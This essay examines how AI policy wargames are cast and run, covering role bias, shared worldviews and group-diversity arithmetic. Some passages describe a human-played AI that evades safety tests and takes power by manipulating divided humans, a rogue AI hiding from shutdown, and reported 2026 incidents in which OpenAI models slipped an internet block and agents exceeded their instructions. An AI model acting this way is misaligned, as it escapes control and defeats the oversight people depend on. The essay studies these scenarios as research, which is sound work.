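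Armstrong recommends about ten sessions, five with one written description and five with another, in case the wording affects the result. He also suggests asking some players to act as they would in the role and others to act as they think the real person would, since nobody knows which works better. If seven of the ten groups agreed on a shorter test, the forecast would be a 70 per cent chance of that outcome. If the dispute were real and still unsettled, organisers would find out within months whether the students were right. They would learn more about students' value as players by repeating this with a dozen disputes about AI than by running any number of games set in the 2030s.

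Such a forecast might still persuade nobody. Before New Zealand's electricity market changed in 1999, the generating company Contact Energy had its executives role-play the managers of competing generators. The result contradicted their beliefs about the market so strongly that they ignored it. One of Contact's managers later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost". Executives would probably find it even easier to dismiss a forecast by students than one from a game they had played themselves.

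## Playing one's own job, someone else's, or the AI

Most of Green's students had never negotiated for a union or run a steel company, and most people in AI exercises have never held the jobs they play either. But organisers sometimes recruit a former deputy secretary or an engineer from an AI company, and then have to decide whether that person should play a familiar job or an unfamiliar one.

### Playing a job one knows

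People who play their own job know things that a character sheet would leave out. If the national security adviser in an exercise asks the Treasury secretary to freeze a foreign AI company's assets by the evening, a former Treasury official playing the secretary may know that the lawyers will need two days and that the State Department will fight the order. An analyst in the same role may simply agree, and the rest of the session will then depend on something that could not have happened. Players who have worked together also know whose warnings to take seriously and who tends to exaggerate.

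Experience can also make players too cautious. Serving officials may stick to existing policy, and former officials may do the same out of habit. Someone who spent years hearing that their department had no power over private companies may dismiss an option that a president would order in an emergency. This matters more in AI exercises than in most others because existing policy covers so little of what happens in them. None of the AI exercises described so far measured this caution, so it is a risk to plan for rather than an established effect.

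Some of the principals in Robot Insurgency played posts they knew first-hand. Smith and colleagues report the four groups together, so readers cannot see whether those principals argued differently from analysts in the same posts. Such a comparison would have suited the players' dilemma over how to respond to a cyberattack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and thought the United States should respond assertively and head off Chinese action around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They doubted the government could do both. People who have served in the Department of War may lean towards confrontation and former diplomats towards cooperation. But analysts who play those departments might exaggerate the split, because rivalry is one of the things outsiders know about them.

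### Representing a post without imitating anyone

RAND's "light roleplay" falls between playing oneself and acting a part. A former deputy secretary can point out that the department would object to a shutdown but argue that it should accept one. An analyst can speak for the Treasury's interests without guessing how a particular secretary would behave. In some other groups in RAND's programme, players have no government posts and draw on their own skills and experience.

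The drawback is that nobody can be sure how a player means a statement. When the player in the Treasury seat recommends closing the stock market, that could be a prediction of what a real secretary would do, the player's own advice, or an attempt to represent the department. The ambiguity does little harm for RAND's purposes. If the government has no plan for shutting down infected robots, it doesn't matter whether the player who noticed was speaking as the secretary or as an analyst. It would matter a lot to an organiser who wanted to forecast a decision. That organiser could ask players whether they think the real office-holder would do the same each time they make an important choice. The question takes seconds, and the answers would show how far the players' advice differs from their predictions.

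### Playing someone else's job

An engineer who plays the president has no official position or government career to protect. Playing an unfamiliar role may also change how the player sees the people who do that job. Gruetzemacher and colleagues believe that Intelligence Rising gives players more empathy with governments and companies, and makes them less satisfied with simple explanations of AI leaders' actions. Running the game had a similar effect on the facilitators, who came to think that information and lobbying would not change companies' behaviour much unless their incentives changed too. The claims about players are based on the facilitators' impressions from conversations during games and just afterwards, when people are most likely to feel they have learned something. The team has started a separate study using surveys and interviews.

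However, players may learn something wrong about the other viewpoint, because playing an assigned role depends on guesswork. Intelligence Rising's mostly American and European players were more comfortable playing Western leaders than the Chinese government or a Chinese company, but the facilitators found no clear sign that confident players gave more accurate portrayals. They had little to check the portrayals against, since the real leaders were not there and the events had not happened. An American who plays the US president fluently may mainly be repeating what commentators say about presidents. Players also became more confident in their roles over the four years of games, so the later games could have looked more convincing without being more accurate.

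Even American players of Intelligence Rising struggled to switch quickly between presidents of different parties. The game holds a US election every two turns, which represent four years. A die roll, adjusted for factors such as unemployment and foreign interference, decides the winner. If the other party wins, players who were acting as a Democratic administration, for example, must start thinking like a Republican one.

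This difficulty affects one of the game's main lessons about American politics. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually broke earlier agreements and tended to end badly for the world, though how badly depended on how the players portrayed the new president. The facilitators take the wide variation in these portrayals as a sign that nobody knows what such a president would do, but it could equally be a sign that the players found the part hard. A player who has only a minute to switch to playing the other party's president may cancel a treaty just to show that something has changed.

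Organisers could find out by having a second player, preferably one who has worked for the other party, ready to take over if the election changes the government. If treaties survived more often with a new player, the disruption in the original games probably came from the casting.

### The same evidence in different roles

Experiments on business estimates and legal disputes suggest that even sensible people read the same evidence differently depending on the role they play.

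In the first of their *Two Experiments on Bias and Conflict in Organizational Estimation*, Cyert, March and Starbuck (1961) gave people the same figures and asked them for a single estimate, as either a cost analyst or a market analyst. Without being told to lean either way, those in the cost role tended to estimate high and those in the market role tended to estimate low. They seem to have assumed that one kind of mistake would be worse for someone in that job, since a firm is more likely to blame its cost analyst for unexpectedly high costs and its market analyst for disappointing sales. In the second experiment, the researchers made the rewards explicit and examined how they affected estimates within an organisation.

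A similar thing could happen with the results of an AI safety test. Suppose a test suggests that a new model has a 2 to 20 per cent chance of evading its controls. The player who runs the company might sincerely treat 5 per cent as the sensible figure, while the player who would have to handle the disaster might just as sincerely choose 15.

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, showed that a role can have this effect even when people have a reason to be accurate. They gave pairs of people the evidence from a case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000 after an accident, and both people knew they had the same information. Each person estimated what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for a close guess, and wrote down what they thought would be a fair settlement. The pair then bargained as the motorcyclist and the driver, and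 delay cost both of them money.

The researchers told some people their roles at the start and others only after they had read the case and written down their estimates of the judge's award. In the first group, motorcyclists expected about $18,600 more than drivers on average, and 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle. In the second group, the estimates were about $6,900 apart, and only 6 per cent of pairs failed to settle. Both groups had the same financial reasons to bargain hard, so the difference in settlements probably came from how they had read the evidence. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and got largely similar results.

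Professional training doesn't seem to remove the problem. Stark and Milyavsky note that earlier research found that lawyers and law students who represented a client were prone to overconfidence and self-serving judgements of fairness. To test whether people who dislike ambiguity are especially vulnerable, they randomly assigned 468 students from 12 American law schools to one side of an injury case. Researchers have also linked self-serving bias to breakdowns in real pay talks between American teachers' unions and school boards, although that evidence is observational, and each side may have had tactical reasons for what it told the researchers.

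If real negotiators have the bias, an exercise that removed it would be less realistic. Babcock and colleagues' results suggest that people become more partisan when they learn their role before the facts. Green's players learned their roles first, and any resulting partisanship may have improved his forecasts. An organiser who wants to predict how the United States and China would negotiate should probably assign roles first too. If the aim is to judge whether a proposed treaty is any good, players should read the evidence and write down their views before learning their roles.

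Asking for those views again after the game would show how much each role had changed its player's views. The effect can last beyond the game, because someone who has spent three hours looking for arguments on one side will remember those arguments best, usually without noticing. A player who has just defended an AI company's decisions is therefore not a neutral judge of them in the debrief.

### Why no team held back its most advanced AI

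The players' roles may help explain why no team in 43 games of Intelligence Rising delayed deploying its most advanced AI over imminent safety concerns, even when the facilitator offered the choice. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this kind of AI "radically transformative AI" and expect it to change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

The pattern is probably real within this game rather than due to chance. Even if only 35 games had reached that choice, a true delay rate much above 8 per cent would usually have produced at least one delay. The pattern could still have several causes.

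One possible explanation is that players were doing what their role required. In the early games, Avin and colleagues told players to pursue their character's goals. A player who would personally wait might still deploy when playing a chief executive, and might also come to believe that the company's system was safer than the evidence suggested. The Babcock experiment makes this shift in belief plausible, but the facilitators did not record how much risk the deploying teams thought there was.

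Players' beliefs about companies could have led to the same result. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that players usually portrayed AI companies as less responsible than either the American or the Chinese government, especially near the end. Company teams spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was, then cut corners when the race became close. If players thought that real companies behave this way, deploying was the realistic choice, and the finding is a forecast by the players. No team delayed in the four games booked by AI companies either. Those companies' staff may know the industry better than students do, but four games is a very small sample, and the paper does not report which roles the staff played.

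The online version of the game also gave each team its own conditions for winning, and set conditions under which everybody would lose. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn. Each then rolled separately for the safety of its system, and the story went badly if any system was unsafe.

This could discourage a team from delaying deployment. Suppose two companies are ready to deploy, and each system has a 70 per cent chance of being safe. If both deploy, the chance that both systems are safe is 49 per cent (0.7 × 0.7). If one company holds back, the chance of a good ending rises to 70 per cent, but the other company wins. Holding back is the better choice only for a team that values a safe victory by its rival at more than 70 per cent of a safe shared victory (0.49 ÷ 0.7). A player who mainly cares about humanity would easily meet that threshold, but one who has spent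 four hours trying to beat the other company might not.

Victory conditions can't be the whole explanation, though. In games played before the designers formalised those conditions, Avin and colleagues noticed that players almost always kept pursuing more advanced AI as far as their resources allowed, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had proved dangerous. Those observations concern research rather than deployment, but they suggest that players were inclined to race even without formal victory conditions.

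The timing of the choice may have mattered just as much. In the game, a company that delays on the last turn never gets to deploy a safer version, while a real company expects to be in business next year and can release the model then. After several hours of play, the players may also want to see how the story ends.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in some games players did stop earlier, pausing AI development before it reached human level to allow time for safety checks, and that this often prevented a catastrophe. They add that such caution is perhaps less realistic. So players in these roles could accept a pause when there was still time to benefit from it. An early pause is not fully comparable to the final decision, though, because the pause may have involved several teams, while the final decision belonged to the team about to deploy. Agreements to slow down were also fragile.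 In the few games that had one, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it was complying, and usually at least one was not.

Organisers could separate these explanations by privately asking each player, at the moment of deployment, how likely the system is to be unsafe, whether the real company would deploy it, and whether the player personally would. A surprisingly low estimate of the danger would suggest that the role has biased the player. A player who would personally wait but thinks the company would deploy is acting on a belief about companies. A player who deploys despite expecting the real company to wait is probably responding to the game. Organisers could also keep the number of turns secret, so that players don't know which one is the last.

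### A real pause

In September 2026 OpenAI did stop training and evaluating models, though it was not holding back one that was ready for release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October and explains that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), experimental models had got around the company's internet block through a flaw in DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses.

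News reports at the time gave a slightly different account. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, wrote that OpenAI decided to pause hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. OpenAI made that disclosure on 25 September, five days after the start date it later gave. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to need more pauses. Condon counted this pause as OpenAI's second in three months.

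An event from August more closely matches the decision in the game. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused parts of its work on Astra, its latest model, but would eventually release it. Axios thought this might be the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks.

These pauses show that a company in a fierce race will sometimes accept a short delay for safety, so a player who assumes that no AI company would ever stop is too pessimistic. But OpenAI did not face the choice players face in the game, where a rival may be about to deploy a system that transforms the world and nobody gets another turn.

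Intelligence Rising could hardly have produced a pause like OpenAI's anyway. Each turn covers two years, so an 11-day halt, or even a six-month one, would fit within a single turn. The AI 2027 exercise, whose rounds cover a few months each, is better suited to studying delays as short as those companies have accepted. Its players could also find out in the next round whether a rival had used the delay to overtake them.

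### The role no human has held

Whoever plays a superhuman AI has to guess both what it would want and what it could do, because nobody has experience of being one. Someone playing a Treasury official who knows nothing about the Treasury can at least ask a person who has worked there.

RAND avoids the problem in Robot Insurgency by having no one play the AI. The rogue agents take over factories and other systems, but they never communicate and have no known motive. Smith and colleagues found that players tried to work out the AI's goals before choosing a response, and wanted to understand its psychology better so that they could communicate with it. Because no one plays the AI, RAND can keep its behaviour much the same from one group to the next, but players can't find out how they would respond to an AI that offered them a deal or lied to them.

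Intelligence Rising has no player for the AI either. The teams build the AI, and a dice roll at the end typically determines whether it is safe. This is true even when the teams have agreed to wait for a safe system and have all kept to the agreement. The players' earlier work on safety still matters, but no one has to imagine the AI's point of view.

The AI 2027 exercise has a person play the AI. In the session described earlier, that was Adler, whose years of safety work at OpenAI made him about as qualified as anyone. He still admitted that his plans were probably all worse than what a real superintelligence would come up with. A different player could have made the AI behave differently. A researcher who has read a lot about AI takeover knows many ways for an AI to deceive people. An engineer who spends the day fixing unreliable AI agents might have the AI fail in clumsier ways that the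 other players notice sooner.

Setting the AI's goals at random, as Adler did with dice, means the player doesn't choose them. In a 2026 run of the exercise, the AI player drew the goals from a distribution of good, dangerous and mixed goals. This prevents players from always choosing the kind of AI they fear most, but the organisers still choose the distribution. If they give dangerous goals a 70% chance, about seven runs in ten will start with a dangerous AI, whatever the real chance is. Most people play only once, so they see the result of one draw and may remember it as a likely future.

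The player also has to decide what the goals mean in practice. The AI in the 2026 run wanted power but accepted some ethical limits. The companies' safety tests missed these goals because they mainly covered flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI avoided. By that stage everyone with influence was taking advice from AI systems, and the AIs won easily by exploiting the humans' disagreements. One participant doubted afterwards that real AI systems would be as persuasive as they are in these games. A player who shared that doubt might have relied on persuasion less, and a facilitator might have let it succeed less often.

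Humans had won just as easily in an earlier run, in which an unusually worried and capable US government led an international pause. In the 2026 run, China was the unusually worried and capable government, but it had much less power to make others stop. The governments' positions probably explain a good part of the difference. To measure the AI player's contribution, organisers would have to repeat a run with the same scenario and the same AI goals, changing only the person who plays the AI.

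Having one person play the AI also builds in an assumption about how unified AI systems will be. There may be millions of copies with different instructions, some working for companies and some for members of the public. The player in the 2026 run allowed for this by having AIs with different instructions come into conflict. This was manageable because the exercise concentrated most of the computing power in a few groups of AIs. But one person still had to imagine both sides of those conflicts, so the two sides were unlikely to surprise each other.

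Organisers can make up for some of a human player's limits. They could give the AI role to a team of three, tell the team what other players are doing in secret, or allow it more time to plan between rounds. These changes would give the team some of the advantages that a superhuman AI might have. The facilitator could also require a specific plan for each of the AI's moves and judge that plan on its merits. Without a plan to judge, the facilitator may be tempted to rule that the AI succeeds because something so intelligent would surely find a way.

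The players themselves can make that kind of ruling. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a game among well-known AI thinkers and current or former senior officials. After an AI openly went rogue, the players took a few months to shut it down internationally and unplug all the servers. By then, a very intelligent AI was hiding on a few computers around the world. The players largely agreed afterwards that they had lost, because the AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone by hacking, manipulating people or using a method none of them could think of. A group that thought an AI could do less from a few hidden computers could have judged the same ending a win.

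## What happens when players share a worldview

Most players in the rogue-AI game shared a belief about what a superhuman AI could do, and that belief led them to think they had lost. Players arrive at every exercise with beliefs about how fast AI will advance, how dangerous it will be and how governments will behave. If most of a group holds the same beliefs beforehand, this shared worldview can affect the outcome at several points without anyone mentioning it.

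### One belief, followed through a turn

Suppose eight people play the American and Chinese governments and a leading AI company from each country. All eight assume that the first company to build advanced AI wins permanently. At the start of one turn, the American company learns that its new model can do most of its researchers' work. The company is about two months ahead of its Chinese rival, and its safety team wants three months of testing.

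The assumption first narrows what the players propose. The company suggests buying more computing power. The US government offers emergency electricity for data centres and considers a cyberattack on the rival. Nobody suggests using an action on resilience instead of speed, although researchers have. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that an all-out race driven by this assumption endangers the United States. They propose to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

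Other moves come up but seem implausible. One player suggests that both companies test for three months under inspection. Another asks why China would keep its word when a few weeks of cheating could let it dominate the world. That objection is strong if the first company wins for good. It would be much weaker if the loser could catch up by the summer, but nobody at the table expects that, so the first player drops the idea.

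The American company then skips the tests and releases its model, and the facilitator has to decide whether the Chinese company can still catch up. The facilitator shares the players' assumption, so he gives it a 20 per cent chance, rolls the dice and announces that it has failed. A different group might have persuaded him to raise the chance to 50 per cent, but this one expected the failure. The debrief is supposed to expose a facilitator's biases, but players object only to rulings that seem wrong to them.

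Finally, the facilitator's assumption can end up reported as a finding. If the organiser ran this turn ten times, the first company would win about eight times. With a facilitator who thought the odds were even, it would win about five times. A report could truthfully say that the first company won eight runs out of ten, and readers might take that as evidence of a first-mover advantage. But the result reflects only the facilitator's 20 per cent estimate and chance, and a hundred more runs would only reproduce that estimate more precisely.

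The decision to skip the tests is better evidence, because it shows what people who hold this belief may do. RAND has published a model in which the choice to speed up depends on how large the benefit of being first seems, compared with risks such as losing control of the AI or starting a war between great powers. The model leaves out much of the real race, but it shows that perceptions alone can produce one. If an organiser recruits eight people who see an enormous prize for coming first, they will probably race.

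### Two Moonshots

The players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise did not all view artificial general intelligence (AGI) the same way. In the scenario, after China announced its programme to build AGI, a leading American company crossed a performance threshold that it said amounted to AGI and asked for direct government support.

Predd and colleagues found that players who thought the first to build AGI would gain an advantage urged a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures. Players' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered options that could help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. How much time players thought they had depended partly on what they meant by AGI. So two players could accept every fact in the briefing and still disagree about whether the president had to act that week.

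This is the most direct evidence from an AI exercise that players' beliefs about the technology are correlated with their recommendations. It doesn't establish that the beliefs caused the recommendations, because RAND could not assign beliefs to players at random. Someone who already distrusts China may be more likely both to expect a lasting advantage and to favour an aggressive response.

Because the players disagreed, they noticed that they did not know whether a lead in AGI would last, and they wanted the government to be able to assess this quickly. The eight players in the invented turn would not have asked for such an assessment, since they all thought they knew the answer.

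RAND's method of analysing its exercises makes this kind of omission more likely. According to Smith and colleagues, notetakers record each discussion, and analysts then look for the judgements on which the players' recommendations depended. Tension or disagreement between players often revealed the need for those judgements. A belief that nobody disputes creates no tension, so analysts may leave it off the list of key issues even if it influenced every recommendation.

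The second turn of Robot Insurgency showed players whether they had been right about who was behind the cyberattack. Two Moonshots could not similarly correct players' mistaken beliefs about first-mover advantage, because RAND does not know which beliefs about it are right either.

### What Intelligence Rising's players took for granted

In almost every game of Intelligence Rising, at least one team championed AI safety, sometimes only from the middle of the game. Almost every game also included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to, and many such people already care about safety. The pattern therefore may not show that some powerful government or company would champion safety in reality. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that players' personal biases could explain it. They add that some teams may have been cynically pursuing "soft power", one of the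 game's resources.

The games for insurance companies would be a useful check, since insurers have less reason to arrive with a view on AI safety. If a champion appeared there too, the game or the roles would be a more likely explanation than the players' backgrounds, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not break the result down by type of group. A champion often helped but did not guarantee a good ending, and no team delayed its most advanced AI over imminent safety concerns.

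Players often resisted the idea that a single company could become rich enough to "capture the future". The facilitators were unsure whether this was a sound judgement about markets or a failure of imagination, and cited the East India Company's dominance in the 1700s as a precedent. If players think that no company could become so powerful, company teams are unlikely to attempt it and government teams are unlikely to guard against it. Few games will then feature such a company, which will seem to confirm that the danger is small.

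Players found it easier to imagine a country winning, alone or together with its companies. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from reaching the most advanced AI. Such an attack makes little sense unless coming second looks close to defeat. The online game encouraged that view by setting victory conditions. The facilitators held a similar view, as they think the most advanced AI will probably give the first state to acquire it a decisive advantage, or at least appear to.

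Running these games made the facilitators significantly more worried that an AI race could lead to war. They may be right to worry, but the games are weaker evidence of that risk than the number of attacks suggests. If the players, the rules and the person making the rulings all treat coming second in the race as a disaster, each new attack partly repeats the evidence from earlier ones.

The same three people, who were similar in age, gender and affiliation, helped design the game, ran it and wrote up its lessons. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list these overlaps among the study's limitations and say that the facilitators were "both explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". The three also compared notes regularly, so their impressions are not independent. Their growing worries about war could have influenced their rulings in the next game, which could then have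 made them more worried.

Something similar may have happened among the players. The facilitators saw some players change their beliefs a great deal and thought the game made it normal to discuss AI that transforms society. New groups heard about the game by word of mouth, some probably from people it had already persuaded.

### How far the choice of pool can move an answer

Exercises rarely record what players believe beforehand, so they can't show how much difference a worldview makes. Forecasting studies do record participants' beliefs, and sometimes ask two kinds of people the same question.

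*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The participants assumed that, by the end of 2035, someone in the United States had built the first AI system able to make leading teams' research on algorithms and model designs ten times faster. They estimated the chance that the US government had led the project. The government counted as the leader only if it decided when development started and stopped, acquired the finished model, and controlled the use of its copy. Regulating a private project or only acquiring the model was not enough.

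The forecasters gave an average probability of 28 per cent and the experts 40 per cent. The experts' backgrounds included the Defense Department, the CIA and a national laboratory. That experience may have taught them what the government can do, or it may have made a government project easier for them to picture. The gap could also be partly due to chance, since there were only 11 participants and all of them were very uncertain, with 90 per cent ranges that ran, on average, from 11 to 61 per cent.

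If a facilitator used these numbers to decide whether the government took over, it would happen in about three runs out of ten with the forecasters' estimate and four out of ten with the experts'. Nobody could detect that difference in a single session, but it would affect what an organiser wrote after many sessions, particularly if the organiser treated the result as independent of who supplied the odds.

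Other ways of answering the question produced much larger differences. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a similar event a 13 per cent chance. The workshop's organisers also classified 35 past American innovations and found that the government had led 23 per cent of the AI developments but 78 per cent of the megaprojects. Someone who sees advanced AI as the next in a series of AI models will therefore start with a much lower estimate than someone who sees it as the next atomic bomb. Giving equal weight to all five of the organisers' categories produced an estimate of 59 per cent.

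The participants read one another's reasons, looked at the historical data and discussed their disagreements, but this did little to bring them together. Their final estimates stayed very close to their first ones, with an R² of 0.9 between the two, where 1 would mean that the first estimates perfectly predicted the final ones. Players in an AI exercise usually have less time to question their beliefs, and they have a crisis to deal with as well. Most will probably leave with roughly the beliefs they brought, so who is invited has a large influence on where the group ends up.

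A much larger study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, found wider disagreement, and its participants changed their views just as little. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and the others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts about the near future. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with people of their own type, and only later joined a group of the other type. The organisers offered money for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy.

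According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the median expert gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, while the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent. The gap was widest for AI. AI experts put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 3 per cent, and superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent. If these two groups played separate exercises about whether to halt a risky training run, they would begin with very different views of the danger.

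*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. It suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their opinions, especially on questions whose answers would not be known for a long time. People who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how much risk other people saw. A player who makes that mistake may leave an assumption unstated, thinking that everyone else already accepts it.

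The format may partly explain this. Participants commenting on the announcement complained about slow, written discussions, and one recalled that feedback often took more than a week. Players around a table can question one another immediately. But the workshop on government projects included a live discussion, and people barely changed their views there either.

About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Some of the apparent effect of knowing the subject could therefore come from belonging to a community that has worried about AI for years.

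AI experts also differ among themselves. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that many had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. Those who knew least about these ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about AI safety may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to read about it. In either case, an organiser could fill a session with machine-learning engineers or with safety researchers and accurately report that AI experts had played.

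### Whose worldview has been more accurate?

An organiser might hope to settle the matter by inviting whichever side has the better forecasting record. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared those answers with the forecasts.

In 2022, both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress, the superforecasters by more. The institute checked their forecasts for three standard tests of language models and for an AI reaching gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a level AI reached in July 2025. On average, experts had given the progress that occurred on these four measures a 24.6 per cent chance, and superforecasters had given it 9.7 per cent. For the Olympiad result alone, the figures were 8.6 and 2.3 per cent. An exercise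 based on either group's forecasts would have assumed that AI would progress more slowly than it did.

The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI. Experts also expected more than superforecasters did from green hydrogen and from machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, but both technologies disappointed. Across the 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate.

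Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with people's views on long-term risks, including extinction. An organiser therefore has some reason to trust AI experts over superforecasters about the speed of AI progress, but very little reason to trust either group about whether advanced AI would kill everyone. Players' views on extinction are more likely than their views on speed to determine how they treat a dangerous model.

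### What discussion does to people who already agree

The workshop and the tournament brought together people who disagreed. When everyone in a group starts on the same side, discussion tends to push them further that way, an effect psychologists call group polarisation.

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment with 63 people from two cities in Colorado, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. Participants met in small groups with others from their own city to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards, people from Boulder were more liberal on all three issues and people from Colorado Springs were more conservative. Members of each group also agreed with one another more than before, even when they gave their opinions anonymously.

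One explanation is that people in such a group mostly hear new arguments for the side they are already on. Another is that they want to seem at least as committed as those around them. Both could happen in an AI exercise. Safety researchers might start out thinking that a rogue AI would probably survive a shutdown attempt, and finish almost certain of it after hearing six colleagues each describe a different way it could survive.

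Assigned roles could weaken polarisation, because someone has to argue for the company or the Chinese government. But a player can defend a company's interests and still share everyone else's estimate of what the AI can do. None of the AI exercises described so far has published measurements of players' beliefs before and after a session, so the amount of polarisation in them is unknown.

Groups also tend to neglect information that only one member has. Suppose a copy of a secret AI model turns up abroad, and all the players know that Chinese hackers attacked the company last month. Only the engineer knows that the hackers never reached the computer that held the model, and only the lawyer knows that an employee with access to that computer has just left the country. Together, these facts suggest that the employee took the model. The group may still spend its time discussing the hackers,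 because everyone can contribute.

Psychologists call a problem a hidden profile when a group can find the best answer only by combining facts that its members hold separately. In *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. The groups talked much more about information that all members had than information only one had. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

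That figure comes from experiments with a correct answer, which most questions in an AI exercise lack, so it does not apply directly. But a shared worldview could plausibly make the problem worse. If everyone already expects China to steal American models, the hackers seem to explain the theft and nobody thinks to ask the lawyer. The group's notes would then record that players wanted better defences against Chinese hackers, even though the company's more urgent problem was its own staff.

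### When a common starting point helps

If players in a two-hour session spend the first 40 minutes debating whether advanced AI is possible, they use a third of their time before reaching the crisis. Specialists can start on the difficult problems sooner, as the better-informed groups in Intelligence Rising did. Specialists could also work out how to verify a pause in AI training in far more detail than a group that first had to learn what training is.

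Shared beliefs about a scenario's premise do little harm when the players' task is to work out what would follow from it. In Robot Insurgency, a player who thinks a rogue AI very unlikely can still explain who would call the power companies. If nobody has that job, the gap is real whether the chance of such an attack is 1 per cent or 30 per cent. The probability affects how much to spend on closing the gap, but RAND did not design the exercise to estimate it.

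Specialists can also safely rely on a shared belief when others can test the result afterwards. A group of security engineers might assume that a company can protect its models from theft and spend the session designing a way to do it. If another team then breaks into the system in an afternoon, the engineers will learn they were wrong. No such test exists yet for a belief about who would win a race to superhuman AI.

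The argument for shared premises fails when the exercise's conclusion depends on those premises. Eight players who believe the first company wins for good can show which safety tests they would give up first to stay ahead, but not that the first company would win. They also cannot show that real companies would race, unless the people running those companies share that belief.

Real decision-makers sometimes share a worldview. Presidents choose advisers who tend to agree with them, and a company's executives may have joined because they share its founder's view of AI. In such cases, a like-minded group of players can be more realistic than a varied one, provided that the players think like the people they represent. But the people who organise AI exercises or volunteer to play in them may have very different beliefs from the actual decision-makers.

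## What diverse and opposed players add

An organiser who suspects that the players all think alike can invite people who think differently. If the players are estimating a number, simple arithmetic shows how much this helps.

### The arithmetic of different opinions

Suppose three players guess how many years it will take before AI can do most of a research team's work. They guess 2, 4 and 9 years, and the answer turns out to be 6. Their average guess is 5, which is off by one year, so the group's squared error is 1.

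The players' own errors are 4, 2 and 3 years. The squares of these are 16, 4 and 9, which average 9.67. The guesses lie 3, 1 and 4 years from the group's average of 5, and the squares of those distances average 8.67. The group's squared error is exactly the difference: 1 = 9.67 − 8.67. The same relationship holds for any guesses and any true answer:

*squared error of the group's average = average squared error of the individuals − average squared distance of the guesses from the group's average*

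The proof starts by splitting each player's error into two parts: the player's guess minus the group's average, and that average minus the truth. Squaring their sum produces a cross term for each player. These cross terms add up to zero because the guesses above the average exactly balance those below it.

Adding a player changes the individual errors as well as the spread, so a wider spread doesn't always make a group more accurate. If a fourth player guesses 20 years, the spread term rises from 8.67 to 48.69, and the group's squared error rises from 1 to 7.56. If the fourth player guesses 10 years instead, the squared error falls to 0.06. That guess is off by four years, as much as the worst guess in the original group, but it is too high, and the group's average was too low. Experts and superforecasters in the persuasion tournament both expected AI to progress more slowly than it did,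 so averaging their forecasts could not have corrected the error.

A related formula shows how many independent opinions a group is worth. If n players are equally reliable and the correlation between any two players' errors is ρ, their average is as reliable as the average of this many unrelated players:

*n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

A correlation of 0 means one player's mistake doesn't help predict another's, and a correlation of 1 means they all make the same mistake. Twelve players whose errors are correlated at 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent players. Adding twelve more of the same kind would raise that only to 1.9, and no number of them would raise it to 2. Replacing one of the original twelve with someone whose errors are unrelated to the others' raises it to 2.1. Two blocs of six count as about 3.4 if errors are correlated at 0.5 within each bloc and unrelated between them.

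The 0.5 is an illustration, since none of the AI exercises described so far has published such a correlation. Two blocs are also rarely independent of each other. A general and a software engineer may do very different work but have read the same forecast before the session.

### A game follows one path

An exercise usually proceeds from players' decisions, not from an average of their estimates. If the president's player thinks a rival is two months behind and an adviser thinks nine, the president decides whether to order a crash programme and the game continues from there, so the adviser's estimate matters only if it changes what the president does.

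Players with different knowledge can improve a game by proposing more options. Suppose each of twelve players has a 10 per cent chance of thinking of nationalising an AI company. If the players think independently, the chance that at least one will think of it is 72 per cent. If they all learned about AI policy on the same course, so that either everyone thinks of it or nobody does, the chance stays at 10 per cent. Most real groups will fall between these two cases.

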